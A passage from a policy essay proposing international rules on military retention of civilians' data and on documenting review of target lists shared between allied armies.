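Data about civilians do not fit well in any of these rows. A contract can set a date for deleting the phone calls an army records, but the people recorded cannot enforce it. The General Assembly is the most suitable place to start, because it can bring together human rights and disarmament experts, and nearly every country whose citizens' data might be held has a vote there. Governments that regard wartime intelligence as outside human rights law will resist, so a first text might only ask states to publish how long they keep data on people they do not suspect.

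Allies also have a practical reason to begin among themselves, because they exchange target lists. Suppose another army sends the brigade a list of 50 warehouses that its staff approved after 20 seconds each. The brigade's officers may assume somebody has checked the list properly and review it less carefully than their own system's output. A rule on shared lists could require each entry to state when the target was last observed, where the evidence came from and how long a reviewer spent on the entry. The brigade could then send back the entries nobody had examined, or check them itself before an aircraft took off.
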